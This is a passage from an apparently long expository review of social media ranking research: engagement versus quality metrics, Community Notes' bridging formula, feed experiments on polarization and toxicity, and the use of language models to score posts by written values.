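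A team that judged these changes by short-term activity, as teams do in launch tests, would have kept the clickbait and rejected the demotion of tabloid videos. KGI therefore wants platforms to run holdouts for at least 12 months. The public results don't show whether 12 months would have been long enough at Facebook, because they cover only the first month and the end of the second year.

The evidence for both experiments is second-hand. Facebook's one-month result comes from a leaked 2019 internal document, and the two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Leaked documents are valuable because employees wrote them to inform colleagues rather than impress the public, but they seldom contain enough detail for anyone to repeat the analysis. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the size of the fall after two years or a margin of error for either result. Readers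 can therefore learn the direction of the quality terms' effect on activity from this experiment, but not its size.

The YouTube result is the company's own account of its success. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive there, described it in a book by John Doerr, an early investor in Google. YouTube would have had little reason to publicise a demotion that permanently reduced watch time, so similar experiments with worse results may have stayed private. KGI recommends publishing the aggregated results of long holdouts and having independent auditors check them, which would help here too.

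Both experiments could also underestimate the benefits of quality terms, because testing them on only some viewers doesn't capture how publishers would change what they produce. Publishers have less reason to make clickbait if a platform ranks it lower for everyone.

Most workshop participants believed that many quality metrics significantly increase long-term retention, and these two results support that belief. However, retention only measures use. YouTube's viewers eventually watched more, but nobody has published whether they were more glad that they had watched.

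### Who decides what counts as quality

*YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that YouTube had adopted a new internal measure of success while still deciding what "quality" meant. Critics of quality scores object to someone at the company making that decision. A ranking based on clicks or surveys gives people who like tabloid videos more of them, while a quality term ranks those videos lower even for people who have thought about it and want them. Calling a video "trashy" is a judgement of taste, and the people who write the guidelines may simply have different tastes from the people who watch.

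The objection is more serious in politics. Facebook used labels from outside fact-checkers in its ranking for years. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its US fact-checking programme, saying the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Whether or not he was right, a quality signal that depends on a company trusting its judges can disappear when the company changes its mind. Fixed rules don't avoid the problem, because a rule that favours well-connected websites favours established institutions over their critics.

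One reply is to publish the criteria. Google's public manual, for example, bars raters from using their personal opinions, religious beliefs or political views, and requires them to represent the cultural standards of the place they rate for. People can then argue about the criteria, including whether "cultural standards" will disadvantage minorities there. But publishing the criteria doesn't reveal how much the ratings affect the results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) quotes John Mueller of Google warning that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". X, by contrast, has published its weights on user actions but not the systems that predict rule violations. An outsider needs both the criteria and the weights to tell how a judgement of quality affects a post.

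Platforms can also check their scores against what users say. In 2019 Facebook asked users whether particular comments were high or low quality. Higher ratings were associated with less bullying and incivility, and models based on the answers reportedly performed well in languages other than English. This suggests that many people share a rough standard for comments. But the evidence on survey wording showed that a company can keep changing the question until the answers match its existing score. A fairer test would fix the question in advance and report the answers separately for different groups. If 70% of users call a type of video worthless and 30% value it, the average supports demoting it, which the minority would reasonably resent. Some platforms instead look for approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

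Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, has compared engaging but unwelcome content to a car crash. He says people can't look away, but hardly anyone would say yes if asked whether they wanted to see another (quoted in Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*). Pinterest uses both surveys and manual quality labels to counter the problem. Ready's example justifies a single score for everybody only because nearly everybody would give the same answer. Where answers differ, as they probably do for tabloid videos, the example supports predicting each user's answer.

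The most cautious reply is to base quality scores only on whether an item's form is deceptive. A rater can tell that a title has nothing to do with the article, that an advertisement imitates a search result or that an author has invented a medical degree, without deciding whose politics are right. Even readers who love gossip don't want a headline that promises gossip and leads to advertisements. The Facebook experiment gives this approach some support, because the terms against clickbait and ad farms had the largest effects. The results may still favour one side. If one party's supporters run more sites with misleading headlines, a penalty on such headlines will reduce that party's reach more, even if raters apply it fairly.

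Scoring items only on deceptive form would also miss much of what Google's raters now mark down. Google protects one-sided opinion and claims on which people can reasonably disagree, such as which healthcare system works best. But it tells raters to give the lowest rating to harmful claims that contradict expert consensus, even when the author believes them. A person who sincerely posts under her own name that lemons cure cancer is not deceiving anyone about who she is or why she is writing, so a score based only on deceptive form would not mark her post down.

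## Judging what a recommendation does to society

Someone who reads the post about lemons and cancer may enjoy it, say in a survey that it was worth her time, and send it to a cousin who has just found a lump. If the cousin puts off seeing a doctor, the recommendation has done serious harm, but nothing in the reader's behaviour or survey answers will show it. Economists call an effect on people outside a transaction an externality. Clicks, return visits and item-level surveys come from the reader, so they reflect externalities only when she knows and cares about them.

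The people harmed are often those the post is about, like the pupil in the humiliating clip, and some of the harm happens offline. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence that reducing the supply of hateful content can curb offline hate crimes.

Public debate can suffer even when no single post does harm. If a feed shows a user the ten angriest things her political opponents wrote that day, she may find each one worth reading and still come away with a false idea of what most of her opponents are like.

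Ranking also affects what authors write. After Facebook rebuilt its ranking around exchanges between people in 2018, its researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism, according to a Wall Street Journal article in a U.S. Congress hearing record (2021). Some European parties also changed their policy positions, according to the same article. Facebook's ranking could therefore affect the policies offered even to voters who had never used Facebook.

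### Asking users what is good for the world

The simplest way to account for a post's effect on other people in the ranking is to ask viewers about it. Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". According to Cunningham and colleagues, the poor ratings of very high-reach posts mentioned earlier were especially clear in the top 1–2% by reach. Those posts make up a large part of what people see in common, so a fault in them matters more than the same fault in a post that reaches 50 people.

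*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that a team at Facebook used the answers to train a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts. In early tests, people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce the number of visits or the time spent. The company approved this second version, though a spokesman told the reporters that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

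The survey question also has weaknesses, because viewers have to guess at effects they can't observe. The reader who liked the lemon post, for example, would probably call it good for the world because she thinks it could save lives.

Her answer may also depend on her politics. Suppose 900 Democrats and 100 Republicans see an attack on a Republican senator, and 80% of the Democrats and 5% of the Republicans call it good for the world. The average is 72.5%, which mostly reflects who follows the author. It would be 42.5% if equal numbers from each party had seen the post.

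A platform can also look at how people respond to a post. Facebook employees built a classifier for "hate bait", posts that don't strictly break the rules on hate speech but provoke many hateful comments. Two people familiar with the discussions told Roose and colleagues that the policy team limited it to Facebook groups after determining that wider use would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, disputed this, saying that applying the classifier to pages could punish publishers for their followers' comments and let people reduce a page's reach by spamming it with toxic comments.

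### Approval from both sides

Bridging means favouring items that people on both sides of a divide approve of. It avoids the problem with the senator's critics because even widespread approval from one side isn't enough. A 2020 Facebook study of comments found that content with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than content that attracted only one side. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the signs of quality included less engagement with bullying and more helpful and respectful language.

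The best-known working example is Community Notes, the system X uses to add context to misleading posts. Users write notes, other users rate them, and X shows a note under the post only if it scores well enough. With a plain average of the ratings, the larger or more active side would decide. The scoring model that Twitter's researchers published in 2022, when the system was still called Birdwatch, instead predicts each rating with the formula

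r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

where r̂ᵤₙ is the predicted rating of note n by user u. A rating of 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful. The other terms have these meanings:

- **μ** is a baseline that all ratings share.
- **iᵤ** is the rater's generosity, which is high for someone who calls most notes helpful.
- **fᵤ** and **fₙ** are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If they have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating, and if they have opposite signs, it lowers it.
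- **iₙ** is the approval the note gets beyond what the other terms explain. This is the note's score.

Nobody tells the model who is left-wing or right-wing. It starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each note, which is mostly empty because most people rate few notes. It then finds the values that best reproduce the ratings in the table, a technique that statisticians call matrix factorisation. The viewpoint axis is whichever one best explains why raters disagree. More exactly, the model minimises the sum, over all ratings, of

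(r − r̂)² + 0.15(μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03(fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The first part is the error in predicting the actual rating r. The rest penalizes large values, five times as heavily for the note's score as for its viewpoint. When either could explain why raters like a note, the model therefore tends to attribute the ratings to the viewpoint. In the published version, a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to count as helpful.

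In an invented example of the effect, left-wing raters have a viewpoint of +1 and right-wing raters have −1, all raters are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and μ is 0.2. We ignore the penalty for now.

| | Left-wing raters who call it helpful | Right-wing raters who call it helpful | Overall approval | Viewpoint (fₙ) | Score (iₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |
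| Note B | 38 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 80% | 0.375 | 0.375 |

For note B, the model has to match an average rating of 0.95 on the left and 0.20 on the right, so 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.95 and 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.20. Solving these gives 0.375 for both iₙ and fₙ. Note B has higher overall approval than note A, but it falls below 0.40 while A passes. B's 30 extra left-wing raters don't raise its score, because in this simple case the score depends on the average rating within each side, not the number of raters. With the penalty included and the other values held fixed, the scores fall to about 0.43 for A and 0.31 for B, so A still passes and B still doesn't.

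Cunningham and colleagues report that, in Twitter's own research, notes with more diverse support were rated more helpful and were better at correcting false information. This is encouraging because both sides can share a mistake, so their approval doesn't guarantee accuracy.

Community Notes has an advantage over a feed because its users deliberately rate notes for helpfulness. Few people like posts by political opponents, so a platform that wanted to rank posts this way would often have to predict what each side would think of them. Researchers have now tried several ways of doing so in real feeds.

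### Changing what people see on X

Most of these researchers measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. They usually ask people to rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 American election campaign. *Science* published the study in 2025. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds without X's cooperation. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them, and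 about one post in ten did.

Participants saw their normal feeds for three days, and then the extension changed the feeds of half of them for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In another, it added hostile posts that other participants had received, which increased exposure by 23%. Northeastern University quotes Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, as saying they were careful not to remove any posts because of concerns about censorship.

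Compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The margins of error are roughly two degrees either way, so the first effect could be anywhere from almost zero to about 4 degrees. But the two experiments had separate participants and gave opposite results, as expected if hostile posts are responsible. Anger also changed by about 5 points on a 100-point scale while people were using the feed, but had returned to normal by the survey afterwards.

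The effect on use is less clear. In the 2024 version of the paper, neither change significantly affected visits, time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published article, reports that participants with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. Demoting hostile posts probably reduces use of a platform slightly, by an amount that a study of this size can barely detect.

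### Five rankers on three platforms

A week is too short to tell whether such effects last. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a six-month experiment with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared the platforms' normal ranking with five alternative ranking algorithms, or rankers. Three of these won a competition among researchers, and the team chose the other two. A browser extension reordered, replaced or added to the top 30 to 50 items in each feed.

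| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarization index |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives depart from type | Not significant |
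| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news on matching topics from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044 SD |

Across all five rankers, the polarization index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines thermometer ratings with questions about having friends from the other party. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment on X, but that figure measured only warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees also includes people cooling towards their own.

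Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so the changes were between 12 and 22 seconds a day. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team says it doesn't know why X differed. The increase on X counts against the common assumption that a platform's own ranking already maximizes how much people use it.

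Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, and news can also be depressing. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but well-being, empathy towards the other side and support for partisan violence did not change significantly. Even people who received extra news did not know more about it.

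The polarization result needs some caution because Stray and colleagues had specified ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankers had affected none of them, and the tests were independent, at least one test would still reach the usual 5% threshold for significance about 40% of the time. The estimates for all five rankers are in the direction of less polarization. This gives the result some support, but the estimates share one control group, so they are not separate confirmations. The agreement with Piccardi and colleagues is more persuasive because their study had different participants.

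The experiment is also weaker evidence for bridging than for changing feeds in general. Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to the idea behind Community Notes, had no significant effect on polarization and was the only one that reduced time on X. Ranking constructive posts higher had a significant effect only in the version that also ranked toxic posts lower. The rankers may differ less than these results suggest, because the experiment was too small to tell them apart.

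A third group of researchers tried to reduce the influence of extreme users. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment around the 2024 election in which William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one demoted people who post extremely often and made toxic posts less likely to appear. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see people in their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, but they did not post, like or share differently.

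After the election, users of the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, Brady said that his team was not making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself". Demoting very frequent posters has the advantage of avoiding such a decision, but treating toxic posts differently seems to be one.

### Filtering out toxic posts

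In a University of Warwick working paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding hostile posts altogether made users feel worse, which is surprising if such posts make people angrier and colder towards each other. Their extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. They counted text as toxic if a classifier predicted that at least a third of human raters would call it rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a conversation. In the control group, the extension hid nothing for some people and a similar share of content at random for others.

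Among the 664 people in the main analysis, filtering raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. The share of people who reached a screening threshold for "moderate" symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Random hiding had no such effect, so the cause was probably the loss of toxic posts rather than the gaps in the feed. At 12 weeks, symptoms were still higher in the filtered group than in the control group.

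The most likely explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from friends and other ordinary users. The harm was close to zero among people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics rather than people they know. Most of the toxic political posts that the extension removed came from the user's own side, where the side could be identified. Someone may dislike a brother's nightly rants about the government and still miss hearing from him.

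This finding needs to be replicated because more than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled are missing from the main analysis, although dropping out was unrelated to treatment. The researchers also added the loneliness question partway through, so fewer people answered it. The result is hard to reconcile with the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which found no effect on well-being after six months, possibly because its anti-toxicity ranker moved posts down without hiding them, so a determined user could still find her brother's posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts instead of hiding them, and being more lenient with posts from peers than with those from influencers and institutions.

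The Warwick paper doesn't measure use, because the team had no record of participants' activity before the filtering began. An earlier experiment by an overlapping team did measure it, with 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022) reports that hiding toxic content for six weeks reduced the time users spent, the content they viewed and the advertisements they saw. Users moved some of that time to other platforms. Their own posts also became less toxic, which benefits everyone who reads them but would not appear in any measure of the users' own satisfaction.

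People's use of a platform can fall much more when it gives up personalised ranking to reduce exposure to toxic content. Kalra (2025) studied hateful content about minorities in an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian video platform similar to TikTok. Showing people random posts cut their exposure to toxic content by 27% and their use of the platform by 35%. They also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw, so the spread of those posts probably fell by less than exposure did. Random selection also removes everything useful about ranking, so the 35% drop is not an estimate of how much use would fall with methods that target hateful content more precisely.

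In these experiments, the viewer's interests conflict with everyone else's. If filtering makes the viewer lonelier but reduces hostility towards people who never see her feed, her satisfaction and health are not enough to decide whether to filter.

### Why the 2020 election studies found no effect

The largest earlier experiments found no measurable effect on polarization. During the 2020 American election, Meta and outside academics ran separate experiments in which some consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed, saw no reshared posts, saw fewer posts from like-minded sources, or saw no political advertisements. People's feeds changed considerably, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

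The Challenge's team favours the explanation that the 2020 experiments tested different things. A chronological feed reorders posts without regard to what they say. Some critics had thought it promising, and Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists less polarization among the results researchers expected. But people with chronological feeds also saw more untrustworthy content, which could have cancelled out any benefit from ending engagement ranking. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* adds that Facebook's leaked internal papers never treated such a feed as a reasonable alternative. Showing fewer like-minded sources has a similar weakness, since it changes who is speaking but not how hostile they are. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts from view.

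This is plausible, but the Challenge only partly supports it, because three rankers that selected posts for their content also had no significant effect.

Another explanation is that turning an algorithm off doesn't undo its effect on people's views. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the seven-week experiment on X described earlier, moving users to the ranked feed shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction, but moving others off it had no comparable effect. Engagement followed the same pattern. The accounts people kept following afterwards included those of conservative activists. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off, as Meta's did, could therefore miss effects the algorithm had already had. However, this explains opinions better than polarization, because neither switch changed how people felt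 about the two parties.

Meta's role has also attracted suspicion. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* states that the company paid the costs of the research, and The Decoder notes that researchers could test only changes that Meta had approved. Neither fact shows that the results are wrong, but a change to Facebook's normal feed during the experiments raises a more specific concern. Roose and colleagues reported that, a few days after the election, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its quality scores for news publishers, which made hyperpartisan pages less visible. The control group's feed was therefore calmer than usual, which would make any alternative look less beneficial.

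The results may also conflict less than they seem. In a simple comparison of two groups, researchers would need about 21,500 answers in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations. The Challenge needed fewer because it compared each person's answers before and after, and pooled five rankers. If feeds slightly influence how people feel about politics, the 2020 finding of no measurable effect and the 2024 finding of a very small one could both be accurate. This and the difference in what the researchers changed seem to best explain the differing results.

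### Whether platforms should aim for less polarization

A platform may question whether such small effects are worth pursuing. With a difference of 0.027 standard deviations, a randomly chosen participant with a changed feed would be less polarized than one with a normal feed about 51% of the time, compared with 50% if the change had no effect. One-off efforts, such as a conversation with a member of the other party, reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 degrees.

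Stray and colleagues reply that those larger effects tend to wear off, whereas a platform can leave a ranking change in place for everyone. They expect a platform-wide change to do more than their experiment, which could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. They also expect less polarized users to share less polarizing material, and journalists and politicians to adapt to the new ranking. The shift towards outrage on Facebook in 2018 shows that authors respond to ranking, but they might respond less helpfully than the researchers hope, for example by writing pleasant posts that commit them to nothing.

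A deeper objection is that less polarization isn't always better. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri (2023), in *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, start from the premise that not all conflict is bad. A woman whose state's ruling party has just taken away her right to vote has good reason to feel colder towards it, and a feed that made her feel warmer would do her a disservice. Scholars also disagree about whether affective polarization leads to support for violence or undemocratic rule, and the Challenge reduced affective polarization without detectably changing support for partisan violence.

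The researchers say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. A feeling thermometer can't show which has happened, because it measures how warmly people feel and not whether they have reason to. Reducing exposure to threats and dehumanising language is a safer target, since people on both sides can argue for their causes without either. Even then, someone at the company has to decide what is a threat and what is a harsh but fair accusation.

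Bridging can also undervalue minority views. In the scoring formula above, a note that is true but unwelcome to one side gets a low score, just as a one-sided falsehood does. The model also measures agreement across one main divide, and many minorities are spread across both sides of it. Suppose 3% of users on each side are deaf, and all of them find a post about missing captions valuable, but only 30% of other users do. Average approval is then about 32% on both the left and the right. The two sides agree, but with the same baseline of 0.2, the post scores only 0.12.

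How much this matters depends on the effect of a low score. When Community Notes gives a note a low score, the original post stays in place without the note. In a feed, a low score would mean that fewer people saw the post itself. A platform could limit the damage by using bridging only to compare posts on subjects that already divide its users along party lines, and leaving captions to the people who care about them. It would still have to decide what to do about an unpopular minority whose rights have become a party issue.

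## Using language models to judge recommendations

In several of the experiments on polarization, a language model judged each political post against a written description. Unlike an ordinary classifier, a language model can work from the description without needing many labels from human raters. A company can write a page defining what counts as support for political violence, have the model apply it to every post, and revise the standard by editing the page. Judgements that used to need a person become practical to use in ranking, though they now depend on the wording of the page and on how the model interprets it.

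### Turning a concept into a score

The eight attitudes that Piccardi and colleagues looked for on X come from *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023). A societal objective function scores posts by a concept that social scientists have already defined and tested. Jia and colleagues chose anti-democratic attitudes. Political scientists had measured these in a study of 32,059 people, using questions such as whether violence is justified if the other party wins more elections.

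A survey measures what a person thinks, so the researchers had to adapt the concept to posts. They asked how far a post would promote each attitude in its audience, and wrote criteria for rating this. For partisan animosity, the criteria are name-calling and emotional or exaggerated language. A post gets 1 if it has neither, 2 if it has one and 3 if it has both. The ratings for the eight attitudes add up to a total between 8 and 24. If the angry political clip got 3 for partisan animosity, 2 for opposition to bipartisan cooperation and 1 for everything else, its total would be 11. Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts this way. Their agreement was 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

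The researchers then put the same criteria into a prompt for GPT-4. In the prompt, they name and define an attitude, list the criteria, and ask for a rating with a reason. They refined the wording on 205 of the posts and tested it on the other 200, where GPT-4's totals correlated at 0.75 with the human totals.

GPT-4 was less consistently accurate when rating single attitudes. The human raters gave 99% of the test posts the lowest rating for support for undemocratic practices, so a program that always answered 1 would have been right 99% of the time. GPT-4 was right 72.5% of the time. The criteria may partly explain these errors, because they assign a 2 to any post with name-calling or emotional language, even if it doesn't mention undemocratic practices. Jia and colleagues found that the errors had little effect on the overall ranking. But a platform that wanted to demote only posts supporting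 undemocratic practices could not rely on that rating, even if the total score seemed accurate.

Jia and colleagues tested three ways of using the scores in a mock feed. They moved high-scoring posts to the bottom, replaced them with other posts, or covered them with a warning. Among 1,380 American partisans, those who saw the warnings perceived a much greater threat to free speech than those who saw any other feed. In a second experiment, with 558 people, ranking posts by GPT-4's scores instead of by engagement reduced partisan animosity about as much as ranking them by the human scores did. But reducing animosity may not require scoring posts, since a chronological feed did about as well in the first experiment.

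### Letting users weight the values

Jia and colleagues chose one concept for everyone. The system in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* lets each user choose among 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition and achievement. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. GPT-4o reads a post's text, images and links and rates each value from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's score is

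score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where each v is the model's rating and each w is the user's weight. This has the same form as a platform's value function, with ratings of the post in place of predicted actions.

Suppose the model rates the angry clip 4 for power and 3 for societal security, and the explainer 2 for tolerance and 3 for independent thoughts, with 0 for everything else (these figures are invented). For a user who weights tolerance at 1, independent thoughts at 0.5 and power at −0.5, the clip scores −2 and the explainer 3.5. For a user who weights power and societal security at 1 and everything else at 0, the clip scores 7 and the explainer 0.

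The formula can't express a preference that depends on context, such as wanting tradition in recipes but not in politics. The rating scale also loses information, because a post gets 0 for tolerance whether it attacks tolerance or has nothing to do with it. The system only reorders posts that X's algorithm has already selected, so predicted engagement still determines which posts are available.

The researchers tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their own values. In the first experiment, 141 Americans filled in a questionnaire about their values, then compared pairs of unlabelled feeds made from their own X timelines. One feed in each pair ranked posts by a value the participant held strongly, and the other kept X's order. Participants picked the right feed in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. They did much better when the value was caring (89.7%) than when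 it was avoiding upsetting other people (47.1%), although the second figure comes from only 17 trials.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed more than one did so 61.5% of the time. Within the second group, the number of sliders changed made no significant difference. A feed can follow someone's weights exactly and still be hard to recognise, because each value affects only some of the posts. But people who can't tell what their sliders are doing will find it hard to correct a bad setting.

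Recognising a feed is also different from preferring it. Participants used the tool in a single paid session, and nobody has shown that they would keep using it. Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders, the resulting order of posts had a correlation of only 0.06 with X's order. This shows only that the two rankings differ, since a random order would also have a correlation near zero with X's. It doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. People's slider settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with their answers to the values questionnaire, which is better evidence that the sliders meant something to them.

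*Alexandria* offers a much longer list of 78 values. Its developers collected 145 from six academic sources, removed those that a model can't identify in a single post, and merged those that usually appeared together. Users can rank the values up or down in a browser extension for X. GPT-4o-mini rates each value a user has chosen as absent, weak or strong in a post, and the extension adds up the weighted ratings.

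Ten of 12 people interviewed preferred the full list to a shorter one. In an experiment with 257 people, 44 had the full list and the others had one of the six shorter original lists. People whose short list included "equality" gave it an average weight of 0.50, compared with 0.07 among those with the full list. The developers suggest that people with more choice used more specific values, such as tolerance or broad-mindedness. If so, a short list can make people appear to care about a value when they are only using it as the closest available substitute. The full list included about two-thirds of the values that people with short lists said they had missed, but not "queerness" or the accumulation of great wealth.

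"Diversity of content" is one of the values the developers had to remove, because no single post can show it. A model that rates posts separately won't detect that a feed contains ten versions of the same complaint.

### Asking a model to rank the whole list

A model that sees all the candidates together can at least be told to vary them. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave language models titles and summaries of up to 150 words for the last ten YouTube videos a person had watched and 30 recommended videos, and asked them to reorder the recommendations. The viewing histories came from Americans whose desktop browsing the media company Nielsen recorded in 2021 and 2022. Nielsen's records don't include recommendations, so automated accounts replayed the histories on YouTube and saved the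 sidebar recommendations. This produced 9,848 sessions from 97 people.

Ghasemian and colleagues compared two prompts. In the first, they asked the model only for videos that fit the viewer's recent history. In the second, they also asked for a range of legitimate political viewpoints and told the model to rank conspiratorial or extremist videos lower. The main results cover right-leaning sessions because the data contained few left-leaning ones.

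The table shows the probability that a conspiratorial or extremist video ranked above one that was neither. A value of 0.5 means neither kind tended to rank higher. YouTube's own order scored 0.48.

| Model | Fit with history only | With the added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

With the first prompt, two of the three models moved such videos up. With the added instructions, all three ranked them lower than YouTube did. The added instructions also made the rankings somewhat less relevant. The probability that a video on the viewer's main topics ranked above one on other topics fell from 0.57–0.61 to about 0.55, which was still above YouTube's 0.51. The request for varied viewpoints made the top ten videos more politically varied than under the first prompt, but no more varied than in YouTube's own order.

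No viewer saw these rankings, so the results concern what people would be offered, not what they would watch or think of it. GPT-4o-mini decided which videos were conspiratorial or extremist, but when researchers checked a sample, only 62% of the videos it had flagged deserved the label. Using one language model to check another could also hide mistakes that the two share. But the added instructions had the smallest effect on GPT-4o-mini's own rankings, so shared mistakes probably don't explain the improvement.

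Ghasemian and colleagues also tested whether the models matched a viewer's topics or her politics, which usually go together. They built artificial histories in which the two conflicted. For example, a viewer had watched only strongly right-wing videos about abortion, and the candidates were strongly left-wing videos about abortion and strongly right-wing videos about other topics. On abortion and immigration, every model favoured videos on the same topic, even though they came from the other political side. On elections, the models tended to favour videos from the same side instead. The researchers attribute this to election videos also discussing the economy, abortion and immigration, which makes the topic harder to match. A simpler method that compared the texts by similarity favoured the same topic even on elections.

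When all the candidates were about the same topic, every model favoured videos from the viewer's side. For a strongly right-wing viewing history on immigration, the probability that a strongly right-wing video ranked above the others was between 0.80 and 0.89. The prompt specified relevance but did not mention politics, and the models' treatment of political leaning varied by subject.

### What Grok does in X's ranking

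The part of X's ranking system that orders posts predicts engagement, although X associates the system with Grok. MEXC's *X milik Elon Musk Membuka Sumber Algoritma Bertenaga Grok*, an Indonesian repost of a Decrypt report, quotes X's engineers as saying that the new algorithm uses the same transformer architecture as Grok. A transformer is a neural network that learns patterns in sequences. Chatbots use one to predict the next piece of text, while X's ranker, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, uses one to predict what will interest a user next from the last 128 posts they engaged with.

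According to Business Today's *Decoding X's algorithm*, the ranker's scores boost "high-quality content", but a score made from predicted likes and replies measures quality only if people engage more with better posts. The ranker shares a design with Grok, but that doesn't mean it applies any written standard of what is good. X's August 2026 code contains some judgements about what makes a good feed, such as the bonus for new authors and the measures against monotony that Antipov reports. A platform can make these adjustments to the ranking formula without a language model.

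Grok comes closer to acting as a judge in X's filters, but its labels there don't help choose the better of two acceptable posts. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that the August release includes the system for filtering problematic content. But outsiders can't see exactly what Grok is asked or test its answers without the Grok components that X withheld. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Elon Musk promised in July to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that it matches what X runs.

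### Whether the ratings are valid

The best evidence for model judges is that they agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, GPT-4o's ratings of 4,562 posts differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on a 0-to-6 scale, while a single human rater differed from the average of the others by 1.07. *Alexandria* reports a similar result for 12 of its values, with errors of 0.45 for the model and 0.61 for people on a 0-to-2 scale.

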